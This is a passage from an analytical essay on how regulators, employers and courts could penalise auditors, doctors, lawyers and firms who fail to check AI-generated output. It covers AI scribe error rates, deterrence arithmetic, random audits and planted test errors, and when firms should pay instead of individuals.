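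Audit regulators can already impose large fines, so they mainly need to change what inspectors look for. Inspectors could redo a few AI-assisted steps from the original documents, and regulators could require firms to record who checked each AI summary against its source. A missing record would be a breach even if the summary was correct. Penalties would then depend less on luck, because careless auditors would face the same penalty whether or not their AI tool made a mistake.

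### Clinicians

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace, but a scribe recorded the splint as applied. The preprint's title, *One note in three*, is its headline error rate, though such a rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

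Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes got drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the 27 scribes in use had to meet the rules for medical devices.

Doctors remain responsible for the notes. The UK's General Medical Council requires clear and accurate records, and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing bodies, advised in 2024 that doctors stay accountable when they use AI. The duty also covers AI advice, and a doctor can check a chatbot's suggested dose in a standard drug reference, much as a lawyer can look up a case.

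A mistake in an AI scribe's note is harder to verify because no outside source records what the patient said. The doctor is the best person to notice it, but may be reading the note hours later, after twenty other patients. The next clinician will probably assume the note is true. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) raises the concern that such hidden mistakes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. The malpractice research gives little reason to expect the threat of a lawsuit to make doctors check their notes more.

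The General Medical Council can warn a doctor or send the case to a tribunal, which can suspend the doctor or end their registration, but neither can impose a fine. US state boards can generally fine doctors as well as restrict their licences, and they differ widely in how often they discipline doctors. Neither the council nor any state board is known to have disciplined a doctor for leaving an AI scribe's error in a record.

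Correcting the record and telling the patient, without action against the licence, would be a proportionate response to a single missed error. A doctor who regularly signs notes unread might have to work under supervision for a time. Suspension would suit a doctor who hid an error after learning of it, because the patient might still be taking the wrong drug.

### When no tolerable fine would deter

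An example with invented figures shows why fines alone can't make doctors check their notes. A doctor writes 4,000 notes a year with an AI scribe and values an hour of work at $150. Checking a note takes two minutes, or $5 of the doctor's time, so skipping every check saves $20,000 a year. Suppose one note in 50 contains a dangerous error, one in 200 of those errors causes harm that somebody traces to the note, and one in ten of those cases leads to a penalty. Each unchecked note then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a penalty, so a fine would have to be $500,000 for the expected penalty to match the $5 saved.

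A $20,000 fine, the maximum on the lawyers' grid, would add an expected cost of only 20 cents per note. Losing their career might cost a doctor $500,000, but a licensing body would be very unlikely to impose that penalty for one missed line. The Bonn experiment also suggests that authorities become more reluctant to punish as the penalty grows, at least when they doubt the person's guilt.

Random audits would change the calculation. Suppose the doctor's employer compares 20 randomly chosen notes a year with recordings of the consultations, and acts if three or more contain any error. If one unchecked note in three has an error, the outcomes would be as follows.

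| How the doctor works | Average faulty notes in 20 | Chance of failing the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 6.7 | 98% |
| Checks half the notes, catching nine errors in ten | 3.7 | 74% |
| Checks every note, catching nine errors in ten | 0.7 | 3% |

The penalty for failing the audit could now be modest. If the scribe saves the doctor five minutes of typing per note, losing it for six months would cost the doctor $25,000 in time, more than the $20,000 saved by never checking the notes. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each audited note would need a little over three hours a year. The audit still needs a real consequence, though. In Gujarat, doubling the number of factory inspections improved compliance only slightly.

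Better AI tools would make the audit take more work because errors would be rarer. If only one unchecked note in 20 had an error, the employer would have to review about 100 notes to catch 88% of the doctors who never check. Another method is to plant a harmless, obvious mistake in an occasional draft and see whether the doctor removes it. Airports test security staff similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Before the note reached the patient's record, the software would have to remove any planted mistake the doctor missed.

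Audits also need a recording to compare the note with, but keeping recordings raises privacy concerns, and some patients will refuse. Doctors could be required to sign off on notes from unrecorded consultations, but a signature alone is weak evidence that the doctor checked the note, as the two federal judges' rulings show. The software could ask the doctor to confirm each drug, dose and diagnosis separately before filing the note. Some doctors would click through without reading, so the employer would still need to audit the consultations it could record.

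### When the firm should pay

A penalty should fall on the firm when the firm chose the tool, set the workload and kept the savings. If a hospital buys an AI scribe and then adds two patients to every clinic, the doctor may have no time to check its notes. Fining only the doctor would leave the hospital with the same reason to overload the next doctor.

Firms also encounter rare errors more often than any one employee does. A consultant who writes two unchecked reports a year, each with a 1% chance of being caught, has an 82% chance of going ten years without being caught. A firm that produces 1,000 such reports a year should expect about ten to be caught annually, so its managers have reason to worry about a risk that each consultant rarely sees. Managers can also check drafts before clients see them.

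Some courts have begun to look at how firms check their work. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered the lawyer Kelly Guagenty to take training and create "clear procedures" at her firm, but did not fine her (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). In a case on the New York State Courts website, a judge ordered both a lawyer and her firm to explain why they should not face sanctions over inaccurate or nonexistent citations.

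A group can sometimes identify the person at fault better than an outside authority. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible for a paper, but it would not suspend the thousands of physicists in a large collaboration over one bad submission. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would let the collaboration find the member who posted the paper without clearance and impose the main penalty, though arXiv might suspend that person too. This approach works if the group has its own reasons to be strict. A firm might instead blame a junior employee for a mistake made under a deadline that a senior partner set.

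A written policy shouldn't be enough to excuse the firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a firm-wide warning about AI did not stop a partner from using ChatGPT without checking its output. A firm could earn a lower penalty by showing that it had regularly checked samples of its staff's work and acted on what it found. Without that reduction, managers might avoid sampling, because the results would be evidence that the firm knew about the problem.

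The individual should still face a personal penalty for hiding an error or evading a check that the firm enforced. Otherwise a consultant who expects the firm to pay has less reason to be careful. The firm can pay compensation, such as a refund or the cost of correcting a patient's treatment, because it is more likely to have the money. The distinction between individual and firm makes no difference for a solo practitioner.

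Fines on public bodies are harder to justify, because taxpayers bear the cost and the service may suffer. A police force or public hospital could instead have to publish its audit results. That would put pressure on the managers who decide how much time staff have for checking.
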